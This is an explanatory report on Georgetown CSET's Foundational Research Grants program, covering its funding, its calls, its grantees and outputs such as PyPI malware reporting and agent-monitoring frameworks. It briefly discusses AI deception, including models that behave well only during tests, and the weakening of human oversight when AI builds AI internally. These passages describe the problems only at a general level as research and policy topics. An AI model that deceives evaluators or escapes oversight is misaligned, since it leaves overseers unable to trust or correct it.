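# The Foundational Research Grants program at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

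## What is CSET, and how did it come to run a grant program?

Foundational Research Grants (FRG) is a small program that pays outside technical teams at universities and nonprofits to study questions about artificial intelligence that bear on national security. It belongs to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organization within Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service in Washington. Grantmaking is a secondary activity for CSET. Its own fellows and analysts do most of its research, and it is itself funded by gifts and grants. The program began in 2022, when the center was about three years old and had received most of its money from a single foundation.

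Georgetown founded CSET in January 2019 and opened it to the public the following month. The founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the US intelligence community's research agency. He also sat on a commission on AI and national security that Congress had created in 2018. Several of his recruits had also worked in government, at the Department of Homeland Security, the CIA and the Pentagon. At the launch, Campus Technology's *Georgetown Announces AI-Focused Center* (2019) reported that CSET would spend its first two years on AI. Work on cybersecurity and biotechnology followed. According to CSET's third-anniversary report, the center had two employees in December 2018 and 53 full-time staff about three years later.

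CSET's audience is the people who make or advise on policy in Congress, the federal agencies and the military, and its products suit readers with little time. By 2023 it had 63 full-time staff, and for that year it counted more than 50 reports, more than 25 translations (chiefly of Chinese documents), four interactive data tools, over 300 briefings and eight appearances as witnesses before official bodies (CSET, 2023). By its own estimate, its early studies of semiconductor supply chains laid part of the groundwork for the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. It also trains staff and students who then take government jobs.

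### Open Philanthropy's grants

The money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, which gave $55 million over five years to launch the center. In *Georgetown University*, its page explaining the grant, the foundation predicted that demands for government action on AI would grow and argued that national security officials often focused too much on technological superiority. Being ahead does not prevent accidents, and a single-minded race could make them more likely. Well-advised officials might reduce those risks.

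The foundation acknowledged that it might be too early to give useful advice while the risks of advanced AI remained speculative, and that drawing attention to AI and security might lead to premature regulation. Its case for support was also closely tied to Matheny, and it would have to reconsider that support if he left.

Matheny left for a White House post in February 2021, but Open Philanthropy continued to support CSET. It had given a further $8 million that January, and in August, a month after Dewey Murdick became director, it recommended $38.92 million over three years. It described both grants as general support, which leaves the recipient wide discretion over spending.

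CSET announced the August grant as a $42 million increase that brought its total funding to more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025, and The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, reported the same sums. The funder's lower figure of $38.92 million also appears in Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, a grant listing from Moskovitz and Tuna's own foundation. Neither side's account explains the difference of about $3 million. Adding the $8 million January grant doesn't explain it either, since the two grants total $46.92 million. Total funding exceeds $100 million either way, at $101.92 million using the funder's figures for all three grants or $105 million using CSET's figure for the August grant. The funder's three-year period from August 2021 would end in August 2024, whereas CSET expected the money to last through 2025.

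Other donors gave much less, and some of them paid for particular work. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records $3 million in March 2022 for CyberAI, CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, and CSET announced $500,000 from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation for the same project. In the donor list in its 2023 annual report, CSET placed Open Philanthropy above $100 million and no other donor above $6 million. Even if every other donor on that list had given the most its bracket allows, together they would have contributed about $22 million, so Open Philanthropy's share up to then was more than four fifths.

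Murdick promised in the same report to diversify the center's funding in 2024. An undated job advertisement, Georgetown University's *Financial Operations Manager, Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, describes the same effort and gives a budget of $14 million a year from more than ten gifts and grants. The center made some progress, including another Hewlett Foundation grant, of $275,000, in October 2024. CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the center's 2025 donors. Craig Falls and Google.org gave $1 million or more, Eric Schmidt, Hewlett and others gave less, and companies including Apple and Nvidia gave less still. Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is not listed under either name.

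That absence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the list covers gifts made in 2025 and CSET may still have been spending money from an earlier grant. The top bracket also has no upper limit, so it is impossible to tell from the list whether the new donors have replaced the old donor's funding.

### When the program began

CSET seems to have started the program without a public announcement. The August 2021 release describes research by the center's own staff, and Murdick told The Hoya that much of the new money would go to staffing and research capabilities. Neither account mentions giving money to outsiders.

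In CSET's third-anniversary report, Murdick said he hoped to "experiment with partnerships that provide foundational insights" in treaty verification, the assurance of AI at scale (evidence that systems are safe enough to use) and measures against proliferation. FRG may well have grown out of this idea, since assurance and nonproliferation both later became FRG subjects and the program's name includes the word "foundational". That is still a guess, because Murdick did not mention grants and a partnership would not necessarily involve one.

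CSET launched the Foundational Research Grants program in 2022. The best evidence is a letter to supporters in which CSET's executive director wrote that "last year" the center had reorganized its research teams "while launching the Emerging Technology Observatory and our Foundational Research Grants program." The letter refers to "the rest of 2023," so "last year" is 2022. It doesn't give the month or specify whether "launching" meant that CSET had paid out money or only that it had created the program and begun to plan.

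The remaining clues agree with that date but could not have established it alone:

- On June 22, 2023, PyPI (2023), the public repository of software written in the Python language, announced CSET funding for a better system of reporting malware. This is the earliest dated award in the public record, and CSET's *Foundational Research Grants* page counts the recipient, the Python Software Foundation, among FRG's grantees.
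- CSET's *Call for research ideas*, which invited first submissions by August 1, 2023, introduced FRG as "a new grant program."
- Helen Toner, the program's director, was Director of Strategy and Plans in the founding team. By the time of CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) the title had become Director of Strategy and Foundational Research Grants. The change falls somewhere in a span of more than five years, which is too wide to help.

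The program's creation can therefore be dated more firmly than "around 2022," but its first payment can be dated only to June 2023 or earlier. FRG began giving money before it awarded grants through its 2023 call. CSET planned to choose the winners of that call by December 5, 2023, almost six months after the Python award became public.

CSET has explained only in general terms why a policy center wanted a grant program. It told its supporters that the 2022 reorganization was meant to make the center "sustainable and more manageable" and to extend its approach into new areas. CSET was a little more specific in its 2023 annual report, where it described FRG as connecting technical insights with the center's policy mission. Hiring outside teams would be a sensible way to do that for questions that need experiments or software rather than another policy paper, but the sources do not include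 the discussion that led to the choice.

### Which money paid for the grants

CSET's annual reports and the FRG program page do not tie the program to a particular donor, but the money most likely came from Open Philanthropy. It supplied most of the center's funds when FRG began, and its two 2021 grants were for general support. Murdick said that year that this kind of funding let researchers pursue important topics without being "wedded to short-term project deliverables." The 2022 Hewlett grant and the McGovern grant were for CyberAI, so CSET most likely used its general funds to pay for FRG, a program it had devised itself.

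A second, weaker argument that Open Philanthropy paid for FRG is based on dates. Projects under the 2023 call had to end by December 2025, and 2025 is also the last year that CSET said its enlarged Open Philanthropy funding would cover. The match is consistent with FRG being unable to promise money beyond the life of that grant, but the timetable alone could explain the deadline more simply, because CSET planned to select projects by early December 2023 and allowed them to run for up to 24 months.

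The program may later have received money from other sources too. CSET chose a new group of grantees at the end of 2024, after the funder's stated three years had run out. By then, its newer donors included the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. The 2024 Annual Report lists the fund as having given between $200,000 and $499,999. The fund's interests overlap with FRG's, but CSET does not connect the two. The sums were modest for the center. The largest award possible under the 2023 call, $750,000, is about a twentieth of the yearly budget in Georgetown's job advertisement.

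### The criticism of Open Philanthropy's influence

Dependence on one foundation became a public issue in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarized the charge in Fortune, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. The three senators leading work on AI legislation under Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related issue. Critics feared that the network would push Washington to focus on AI's long-term risks and away from more immediate rules for AI companies. They also saw a conflict of interest, because the foundation had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers. The arrangement was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970,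 which lets nonprofits cover the salaries of people who work temporarily in government.

Lazzaro's summary does not mention CSET, and funding a university research center is different from placing staff in a senator's office. A later Washington Examiner article, *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), made the connection directly. It described CSET as having been "funded almost entirely by Open Philanthropy" when Matheny, by then in the White House, brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. Moskovitz was a major early investor in Anthropic, which later urged the government to keep the chip export restrictions Buchanan had helped design. The Examiner conceded that such ties do not prove that donors dictated anyone's views. Its documents also show that the government reimbursed Georgetown each month for Buchanan's salary, which complicates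 the story. Buchanan replied that he had strictly followed the law and ethics requirements, and that his only superiors had been Biden and senior White House staff.

CSET's standing defense of its independence does not address Politico's article. According to CSET's *Funding Policy*, questions from policymakers and its own researchers' judgment determine its research agenda. Staff must disclose outside interests, and the center does not lobby. A few weeks after the Politico article, in an interview about a different controversy, Murdick told Axios (2023), "We don't have an ideology when we start a piece." Open Philanthropy's closest equivalent is older still and comes from its explanation of the 2019 grant. It named premature regulation of AI as a danger and said that it trusted CSET to share its caution, which is at least in tension with the picture of a funder simply pressing for more rules.

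None of this fully answers the more plausible criticism, that a foundation providing four fifths of a center's income doesn't need to issue instructions because it can choose people who already share its concerns. Open Philanthropy says it backed Matheny partly because it found him unusually attentive to the risks of emerging technology. FRG's stated subject, the security implications of AI "over the long term," is also close to the foundation's own focus on the risks of advanced AI. That overlap would be expected whether the funder steered the program or picked a center that would have wanted it anyway. No published document shows Open Philanthropy choosing an FRG topic or grantee.

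## What is the program for, and how does it choose projects?

CSET writes on FRG's program page that the program exists to explore "foundational technical topics" that relate to the possible national security implications of AI over the long term. CSET's interest in these topics comes from policy. For example, an official who must decide whether a military hospital can rely on a chatbot needs to know whether anyone can show that the chatbot is reliable. Only technical work can settle that, and FRG funds this kind of work.

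### Outside teams and in-house analysis

CSET's in-house analysis goes directly to policymakers. For example, members of the governance team testified to the House Judiciary Committee on protecting American advantages over China in frontier AI, according to CSET's *Our Research*. Data scientists support the analysts with nearly 60 datasets ready for analysis, by CSET's count.

FRG's grantees work outside CSET and may produce an experiment, a method or a piece of software. Policymakers may never read the result. Engineers, auditors or AI developers are more likely to use it first, and someone then has to explain to policymakers why it matters.

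Frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems at or just beyond the current limit of capability, is on both lists. In a 2023 article for CSET, FRG's director, Toner, and Timothy Fist, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, considered how to regulate such systems. They drew on a summer of workshops with academics, company staff and civil society groups, some of them skeptical of regulation.

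The article addressed how a law should define a frontier model and what it should require of developers. Toner and Fist preferred a definition that moves with the leading edge of the field to one that covers every model above a set level of risk. They saw the appeal of a threshold based on training compute, the amount of computation used to build a model. Regulators can measure it fairly easily, and a high threshold would spare small developers. But they doubted that a compute threshold would be enough by itself, because developers would have a strong incentive to adjust their accounting to stay below it, much as people split up bank transactions to avoid the US rule that banks must report any above $10,000. They thought the government should start by gathering information, perhaps through a registry of large models. They considered it premature to write particular tests for dangerous capabilities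 into law, since experts had not agreed on a set of tests.

An in-house analyst can talk to experts and establish that good tests are missing, but someone else has to develop them. Toner and Fist recommended investment in the science of evaluating models, which is the sort of work FRG can support on a small scale. FRG's own statement of interest in frontier AI is much vaguer than their article. CSET writes only that these systems raise questions and policy challenges the program would like to explore.

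In-house projects can also use outside expertise. Toner and Fist, for example, enlisted staff from Microsoft and OpenAI as technical contributors. FRG's published calls require project leaders to come from universities or nonprofit research organizations, which at least prevents AI companies from leading FRG-funded research on their own products.

CSET has explained why it wants this research more clearly than why outsiders should do it. Its stated reasons are that existing safety methods do not suit the newest systems and that companies do much of the relevant work out of public view. Neither reason rules out hiring staff to do the research. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* credits the center's team with "deep technical expertise," so a lack of technical staff may not be the reason for using grants. A likelier reason is that a few expert analysts cannot do the work of a university laboratory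 that can spend two years on one problem. Grants also let a policy center change subjects without replacing its staff. CSET has not made either argument in its description of the program.

### The four areas of interest

The first of the four areas on FRG's program page is AI assurance, or evidence that a system is safe enough to use. CSET wants to know whether methods suited to large general-purpose systems are likely to appear and how soon. It made this the subject of FRG's 2023 call for research ideas.

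Another area is technical tools for external scrutiny. Outsiders need access to privately held AI systems to check how companies build and use them, but access can expose users' data, weaken security or reveal trade secrets. Some tools might reduce these risks, for instance by letting an auditor run a test without seeing the data or the model's inner workings. Features built into computer chips might also help. CSET saw early signs that such methods could work and wanted to find out how well they work in practice.

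AI security and nonproliferation is about how developers can keep unauthorized people from obtaining or using their models. Toner and Fist thought security requirements were closer to being ready for regulation than most other rules, because developers could adapt existing software standards. FRG is interested in making the protection itself more feasible. This goal conflicts with giving auditors access, since each auditor is one more person who could leak or misuse a model. Tools that let auditors test a model without receiving a copy would help with both.

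The remaining area, frontier AI risks and regulations, is so broad that most projects on advanced AI could fit within it. That gives CSET room to follow a fast-moving field, but applicants learn little from it about what the program would fund, so they need to read the calls.

### Assurance: the 2023 call

The policy question behind the 2023 call was whether there is a clear path to using general-purpose AI in high-stakes and safety-critical settings, or whether officials should assume that this will be unwise for the foreseeable future. CSET turned it into the technical question of which assurance methods, if any, will still work as systems become more general and people use them in more open-ended ways.

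Engineers have many ways to assure automated systems. According to CSET, most were designed either for traditional software, which is structured very differently from a machine-learning model, or for autonomous systems that do a specific task in a specific environment. Testers can examine these autonomous systems thoroughly under stated assumptions, for example by listing the conditions that an automatic braking system is likely to meet. Nobody can list everything that people will ask of a chatbot.

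CSET suggested several ways to approach the question. A team could argue that a particular technique, such as mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to understand a model by working out what its internal parts do), will or won't remain useful. A team could also estimate how reliable general-purpose systems will be in 10 or 20 years compared with today's standards for safety-critical systems, giving both a best guess and a best case.

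Another suggestion was to study known faults, such as hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model). CSET wanted to know whether these were "hiccups" of an immature technology or fundamental weaknesses. The answer affects policy because an agency can delay a purchase until a better product is available if the faults are temporary, but has to restrict what it uses the system for if they are permanent.

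The call was open about its premise. CSET sensed a gap between how well engineers can assure small, specialized components and how well they can assure large systems with many uses. Even so, it said that it would consider proposals arguing for any of four positions:

- The gap exists and will persist.
- Fairly simple extensions of existing methods will probably close it.
- New methods could close it.
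- There is no gap.

The last position contradicts the reason for the call, so the invitation is some evidence that CSET had not settled on an answer in advance. The evidence is limited because a funder can invite dissent without paying for it.

CSET was less likely to support work that only improved the best score on an existing safety benchmark (a standard test), studied one narrow category of model, or surveyed existing methods. It made exceptions for projects of all three kinds if they drew lessons for general-purpose systems. These preferences fit the purpose of the call. A higher benchmark score may be a real technical advance, but officials can't tell from it whether the next, more general system will be safe to use.

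### Model releases: the 2024 call

A year later, CSET asked for more practical work that would expand the "toolkit" that developers and outside observers use to assess how to release a frontier model safely. CSET stated that the goal was to create new tools and frameworks, not simply to produce commentary.

CSET thought public debate oversimplified the release decision by often reducing it to a choice between "open" and "closed." In an open release, the developer shares the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, freely online. In a closed one, the developer tightly restricts access to them. Developers also have to decide how to weigh risks and benefits before release, how to monitor use afterward and what to tell others about the model. They had few agreed practices to follow, and companies such as Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were working out much of their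 approach in private. CSET commended the companies for the effort but argued that the secrecy left policymakers and the public unable to judge the results. Better public tools would help outsiders hold companies to account and help developers with less money make better decisions.

The call listed three broad kinds of work. One was assessing risk before release, including risks that could not be estimated from a track record. CSET pointed to a gap in "responsible scaling policies," in which companies commit to stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. Only companies that did not plan to release their weights had adopted such policies, so the policies offered no guidance on when an open release would be responsible.

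CSET also wanted prototypes or analysis that combined some benefits of open and closed release. Earlier research included remote audits, methods that make a model harder to retrain for harmful purposes, and attempts to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. The remaining topic was monitoring models after release. CSET disagreed with the common views that this was a solved problem for closed models and an impossible one for open models. It noted that a developer may want to detect misuse while its customers don't want it to keep their data.

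The 2024 call was broader than the program's general description. According to its program page, FRG funds "technical teams," but CSET was also willing to support non-technical analyses and even position papers, sometimes with much smaller sums. This conflicts somewhat with the request for tools instead of commentary. CSET reconciled the two by making a connection to "the practical realities of model release decisions" the key consideration. A paper on when a developer should withhold a model's weights could meet that standard even if a technically impressive paper with no bearing on release decisions did not.

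The intended users also changed. The 2023 call was meant to help policymakers know what to expect from the technology, while the 2024 call was meant to give developers and their critics something to use. Policymakers would benefit from the later call mostly indirectly.

### Internal deployment

Tools for deciding how to release a model are of limited help when a company uses the model internally without releasing it. FRG's next call, "Risks from internal deployment of frontier AI models," addressed that case.

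There is little firm evidence about its terms. CSET's program page gives the title and links to the full call, which it still marked "In progress" in July 2026. Grantable, a commercial grant directory, lists the same call in an entry last updated on May 23, 2025, which suggests that CSET had issued it by then. The directory gives a maximum of $1 million, a third more than the limit in the earlier calls, and describes the deadline as "Rolling / Open," although both earlier calls had fixed deadlines. Directories often fill in such fields with general or automatic entries, so neither the amount nor the deadline is reliable without confirmation from CSET.

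The outcome is also unclear. None of the nine grants on FRG's program page is described as being about internal deployment. "In progress" could mean that CSET was still choosing projects, had chosen some without naming them, or had not updated the page. If CSET was still choosing, this round was far slower than the earlier ones, which it planned to finish within months.

CSET's in-house work shows why the subject attracted attention. In July 2025 the center held a closed workshop on using AI to speed up AI research. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) reported in *When AI Builds AI* that leading companies were already using their best models, often before public release, to help build better ones. One company employee at the workshop had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand simulated environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone.

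Some participants expected such automation to bring rapid progress toward very advanced systems, while others expected progress to level off much earlier. They broadly agreed that extreme acceleration was possible and worth preparing for. As AI does more of the research, people may understand and oversee less of it, and faster progress leaves less time to notice problems and respond. A company's internal models could also become much more capable than those available to the public, making it harder for outsiders to help manage the risks. Toner and colleagues concluded that companies needed some form of oversight and better practices for managing the risks of internal deployment.

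Lawmakers had also begun to address the issue. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the European Union's main AI law, cites California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. The paper also notes that leading companies' safety policies include thresholds for the ability to automate AI research. Writing for a wider audience in *Fortune*, Toner argued that an AI-driven cyberattack on Hugging Face exposed a blind spot in policy and that oversight must extend beyond testing before release to systems that companies use internally, according to the summary on CSET's *ai governance* page.

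If the directory's date is right, CSET asked outside teams about internal deployment before it held its own workshop. The two efforts probably reflect the same interest, though CSET has not described them as a joint project. CSET's *Letter from the Director* calls the workshop "foundational work" that prepares the center to give policymakers technical expertise. FRG uses similar language, although CSET organized the workshop itself.

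### From a two-page idea to a grant

The 2023 and 2024 calls used almost the same procedure. The principal investigator, who leads the project, had to be based at a university or a nonprofit research organization. In 2024 CSET added that institutions outside the United States were welcome, though they might face extra administrative work if they won. A project could receive up to $750,000 and run for up to two years. The minimum length in 2023 was six months. The 2024 call lists a minimum of three months in the summary and six in the detailed rules, apparently by mistake.

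Applicants first submitted an expression of interest of one or two pages. It named the main staff, gave a rough cost, and described the goals and the research approach in up to 200 words each. Applicants had the most space, up to 300 words, to explain the project's relevance to the call, which meant its connection to policy.

FRG's leaders then invited selected applicants to develop their ideas over one to three informal calls. After the calls, selected applicants could submit a proposal of about four to six pages with milestones, a timeline and a budget. Reviewers made the final choice based on feasibility and relevance.

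| Stage | 2023 call | 2024 call |
|---|---|---|
| Expression of interest due | August 1 | July 3 |
| Discussions end | September 12 | July 26 |
| Proposal due | October 24 | September 6 |
| Decision planned | December 5 | October 4 |

The 2023 timetable allowed 18 weeks from the first deadline to the planned decision, with six weeks for each stage. The 2024 timetable allowed about 13 weeks. CSET kept the six weeks for writing proposals but cut the discussion period to just over three weeks and the final review to four. The staff also had to make their first selection within those three weeks, because the discussion period opened on the day expressions of interest were due. CSET may have missed its planned October decision date, since it chose a new group of grantees at the end of 2024.

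Unsuccessful applicants spend little time on this process, because a researcher can find out whether CSET is interested after writing two pages. The researcher can then adjust the project before preparing a budget. The conversations are probably most useful to technical researchers who have a good method but don't know which policy decision it could inform.

They also give FRG's leaders considerable influence. An applicant who wants $750,000 has a strong incentive to adopt the funder's view of the problem, and an informal conversation leaves no public record of what changed. This could make the 2023 call less open in practice. A team planning to argue that there is no assurance gap might soften its position without being asked. Staff who have helped improve a proposal may also find it harder to reject. Outside reviewers would be a check on this, but the calls do not identify the reviewers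 or specify whether any come from outside CSET.

Some other funders publish more about how they decide. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit that funds work on preventing extreme suffering, particularly from advanced AI, says its fund managers decide by simple majority. It also bars grants to itself and its affiliated projects because of the conflict of interest. FRG's two calls include neither a voting rule nor a conflict-of-interest rule, though CSET's general policy requires staff to disclose outside interests.

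The published procedure does not cover every grant. CSET must have chosen the Python Software Foundation some other way, since that award came before the 2023 call's first deadline.

### The cap on overheads

Both calls limited indirect costs, the part of a grant that pays for an institution's buildings, administration and other overheads, to 10%. CSET did not specify whether this meant 10% of the whole award or 10% of the direct costs, which are the project's own expenses. The Center on Long-Term Risk has a similar limit for universities and makes it explicitly a share of direct costs. On that reading, the largest FRG award would divide as follows:

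$750,000 ÷ 1.10 = about $682,000 for research, and $68,000 for overheads.

Suppose instead that a university charged overheads at 55% of direct costs, a rate chosen here only for illustration:

$750,000 ÷ 1.55 = about $484,000 for research, and $266,000 for overheads.

The cap would therefore add almost $200,000 to the research budget without making the grant larger. If CSET meant 10% of the whole award, the research share would be only slightly lower, at $675,000. The example is simplified, because universities usually exempt some expenses, such as major equipment, from their overhead rate.

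Grantees still incur the overheads that the cap excludes. At a 55% rate, $682,000 of research would normally bring a university $375,000 for overheads. Under the cap it would receive $68,000 and have to find the other $307,000 elsewhere or do without it. A wealthy university may accept that for a project it wants, but a small nonprofit with few other sources of income may not be able to, even though the calls invite both to apply on the same terms.

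## What has the program paid for, and did the work reach policymakers?

CSET lists nine grants on FRG's program page, with a one-line description of each but no amounts or dates. The 2023 and 2024 calls capped funding at $750,000 per project, but actual awards may have been smaller. The grants address four broad questions.

| Question | Grantee | Subject of the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Can people rely on AI systems? | Anthony Corso and Mykel Kochenderfer, Stanford University | Progress and outlook for the reliability of AI |
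| | Tim G. J. Rudner, New York University | Quantifying uncertainty in large language models |
| | Center for AI Safety | Measuring and reducing deception by AI |
| How should developers release and monitor models? | Peter Henderson, Princeton University | Safety of different release strategies |
| | Jessica Newman, Deepika Raman and Anthony Barrett, UC Berkeley | Thresholds for intolerable risk |
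| | Partnership on AI | Monitoring AI agents after deployment |
| How can outsiders examine private systems? | Percy Liang and Daniel Ho, Stanford University | Model access needed for a meaningful audit |
| | OpenMined | Support for the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes |
| How can users report malicious software? | Python Software Foundation | Security reporting for the Python Package Index |

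The reliability grants are close in subject to the 2023 call on assurance. For example, if a language model could reliably estimate its own uncertainty, users would know which answers to check. Deception is a harder problem for assurance because a model that behaves well only during tests will pass them.

Liang and Ho's subject matters to regulators because an auditor who can only send questions to a model may miss faults that access to its internals would reveal. OpenMined is a nonprofit that develops software for studying data without copying it. The governments of New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call after the 2019 mosque attacks in Christchurch to curb terrorist and violent extremist content online. Its algorithmic initiative studies how platforms' recommendation systems affect what people see.

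CSET does not match the grants to its calls. The three on release and monitoring fit the 2024 call best.

At least three grantees have publicly credited CSET for its support: the Python Software Foundation, the Berkeley team and the Partnership on AI. Their projects produced working software, policy recommendations and a framework for monitoring.

### Malware reporting for Python

Almost anyone can upload code to the Python Package Index (PyPI) for other programmers to use, including people who want to steal passwords. Before the grant, people who found a malicious package emailed the administrators, who sorted the messages by hand. PyPI acknowledged in June 2023 that this process could not easily grow or handle duplicate reports, and that it was hard to measure how long removals took. It planned to spend about a year developing an interface through which researchers' software could file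 reports, better tools for administrators, a way to identify trusted reporters, and rules for removing a package automatically after enough matching reports. The announcement did not give the amount of the grant.

CSET shares the credit with Amazon Web Services, which funded a new security engineer, Mike Fiedler, according to the Python Software Foundation (2023). His goals included better reporting infrastructure and faster responses to malware. In PyPI's *Safety & Security Engineer* (2024), Fiedler thanked both funders for making his job and the malware project possible. The Python Software Foundation's *2024 Annual Impact Report* credits both with investing in the job itself. It is impossible to separate what each funder's money achieved.

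Fiedler first replaced direct email with a shared inbox. He then added structured records to PyPI's database, so that each report is attached to the project, release or file it concerns. According to *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024), PyPI added a "Report project as malware" button to every project page in March 2024, and selected researchers began to test the automated interface. Anyone using the button has to log in, give a reason and link to the suspicious code, so administrators don't have to write back to ask for evidence.

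Between March and August 2024, people submitted 498 reports through the new button and 403 through the new test interface. By the end of the year, the foundation had counted more than 2,000 uses of the button. Fiedler also reported that administrators had resolved over 90% of issues within 24 hours since August 2023, and that malicious packages now stayed up for hours or minutes rather than days or months.

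Those figures don't isolate the effect of the new system. The 24-hour figure covers about half a year before the structured reports existed, and PyPI had no good measurements of the old email process for comparison. Fiedler's timing charts also left out nights and weekends, when nobody was on duty. The project did make response times measurable, which was one of its original aims. In its review of the following year, PyPI (2025) counted more than 2,000 malware reports, of which it handled 66% within four hours and 92% within 24.

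Two attacks in 2026 are a better test. Thieves used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of two popular packages, LiteLLM, which connects programs to language models, and Telnyx. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the times for both:

| | LiteLLM | Telnyx |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to first report | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 45 min |
| First report to quarantine | 1 h 12 min | 1 h 57 min |
| Total exposure | 2 h 32 min | 3 h 42 min |

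Quarantine stops people from easily installing a package while administrators investigate. In the LiteLLM case, 13 users reported the package with the 2024 button. In the Telnyx case, reports from trusted users triggered the quarantine automatically, which is very close to what PyPI had set out to build in 2023. The automatic response was slower, though two cases are too few for a comparison. Even with the faster response, the malicious LiteLLM versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times before the quarantine. PyPI now advises programmers to wait a few days before installing new releases.

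By then the open-source security project Alpha-Omega was paying for Fiedler's position. CSET helped pay for the system's early development, and others have paid for at least some of the later work. That is a good result for a one-year project, since many grant-funded tools fall out of use when the money ends.

### Thresholds for intolerable risk

A risk threshold is a limit, set in advance, above which a developer or government would consider a risk intolerable unless someone reduced it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks from their models. The European Union and 27 countries said they would also define thresholds before the next summit in France.

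In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) offered both groups advice on how to do this. They thank FRG for supporting their "ongoing work in this space." FRG may have paid only for work after the first draft, which they published in November 2024, shortly before CSET chose a new group of grantees at the end of that year.

The team surveyed company policies, methods of testing AI and the way other industries assess risk, and then took criticism at a roundtable and an online workshop. Most company thresholds concerned capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone develop a biological weapon. Raman and colleagues consider capability an imperfect stand-in for risk, which also depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. They recommend that developers:

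- compare a model with a suitable baseline, to distinguish a minimal increase in risk from a substantial one;
- test how capabilities interact, and not only each one separately;
- estimate both the likelihood and the severity of harms;
- leave a margin of safety for errors in those estimates.

They accept that estimates for rare catastrophes will be very uncertain, so they propose setting "good, not perfect" thresholds early and erring on the side of safety.

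The first draft dealt with malicious uses of advanced capabilities. After the workshops, and partly in response to a draft EU code of practice, the team added harms such as large-scale discrimination and economic disruption, because a narrow focus on future catastrophes could distract from damage that AI systems already do. This is a fair point, but the broader scope makes the thresholds harder to apply. The Seoul commitments call for thresholds whose breach can be assessed, and the paper's definition of intolerable risk now includes "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms." It would be much harder to agree that a model had caused such a change than that it had helped with a weapon. The broader scope also moves the work somewhat away from FRG's stated concern with national security.

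In June 2025 the same five researchers made their case to a wider audience in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025). They argued that new models had begun to approach the companies' own thresholds and that society had to learn to refuse some releases.

They returned to the measurement problem in January 2026, with a sixth author, in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). Its acknowledgments list no funder, so it can't be counted as FRG's, but it does show how little had changed since the first paper. Many company thresholds for cyberattacks still relied only on capability tests or narrow scenarios, with weak links to evidence. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the risk without specifying a threshold. Meta instead based its thresholds on outcomes such as large-scale fraud. It had also released its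 Llama models' weights openly, so its framework partly filled the gap in policies for open releases that CSET had pointed out in its 2024 call.

Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to combine the evidence. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables connected by arrows, in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that point to it. Their example is phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to obtain a password or money. The variables include how well an AI model writes and how well an email filter works, and the outcome is whether an employee opens the message.

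A simplified calculation, using results from an experiment that they cite, shows why the defender's side matters. In that experiment, 54% of people clicked on links in automated, personalized phishing emails, compared with 12% for traditional ones. But an AI model from 2024 also detected 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms. Suppose that a filter this good blocked everything it detected, and that the emails it missed were no more persuasive than the rest:

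0.54 × (1 − 0.9725) = about 0.015, or 1.5%.

With the filter included, far fewer people click than clicked on unfiltered traditional emails, whereas a test of the attacker's capability alone would suggest that the danger had more than quadrupled. How many people actually click depends on how many organizations install such filters and how attackers adapt, and both sides now have stronger models. Jackson and colleagues built only small illustrative networks, and they concede that nobody yet has a standard method for turning test results into the probabilities used in a network.

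### Monitoring AI agents

An AI agent acts for its user, for example by booking travel or moving money, so its mistakes can do harm before anyone reads its output. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include companies, universities and civil society groups, is developing a framework for catching these mistakes. The organization's *Agents of Change* says that a CSET grant provided seed funding for this work and that the first report is its foundation. It does not make entirely clear whether the grant paid for that report or for what followed.

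In Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, dated September 11, 2025, 13 authors argue for automated systems that monitor an agent as it works, flag anything unusual, and then stop the agent or call in a person. They propose three considerations for deciding how much monitoring an agent needs: what is at stake if it fails, whether its actions can be undone (correcting a draft is easier than recovering a payment), and how much freedom its design allows, such as choosing its own tools or keeping a memory between sessions.

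An agent that transfers money from a customer's account would need strong controls before and during each action, while one that summarizes documents in a test environment would need far fewer. The distinction is useful because monitoring is expensive. The authors say it can cost about as much as deploying the agent, and a badly tuned monitor may give operators too many warnings or miss an important failure. The framework helps a company decide where to spend money on monitoring, but engineers still have to build the monitors.

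Staff from OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub were among the authors, so people at major developers knew of the work, but that isn't evidence that their employers adopted it. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (July 2026), the lead author, Srikumar, was still urging businesses to start building monitoring systems before a public failure forced them to. By then, agents were carrying out transactions and handling sensitive data.

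### Contact with policymakers

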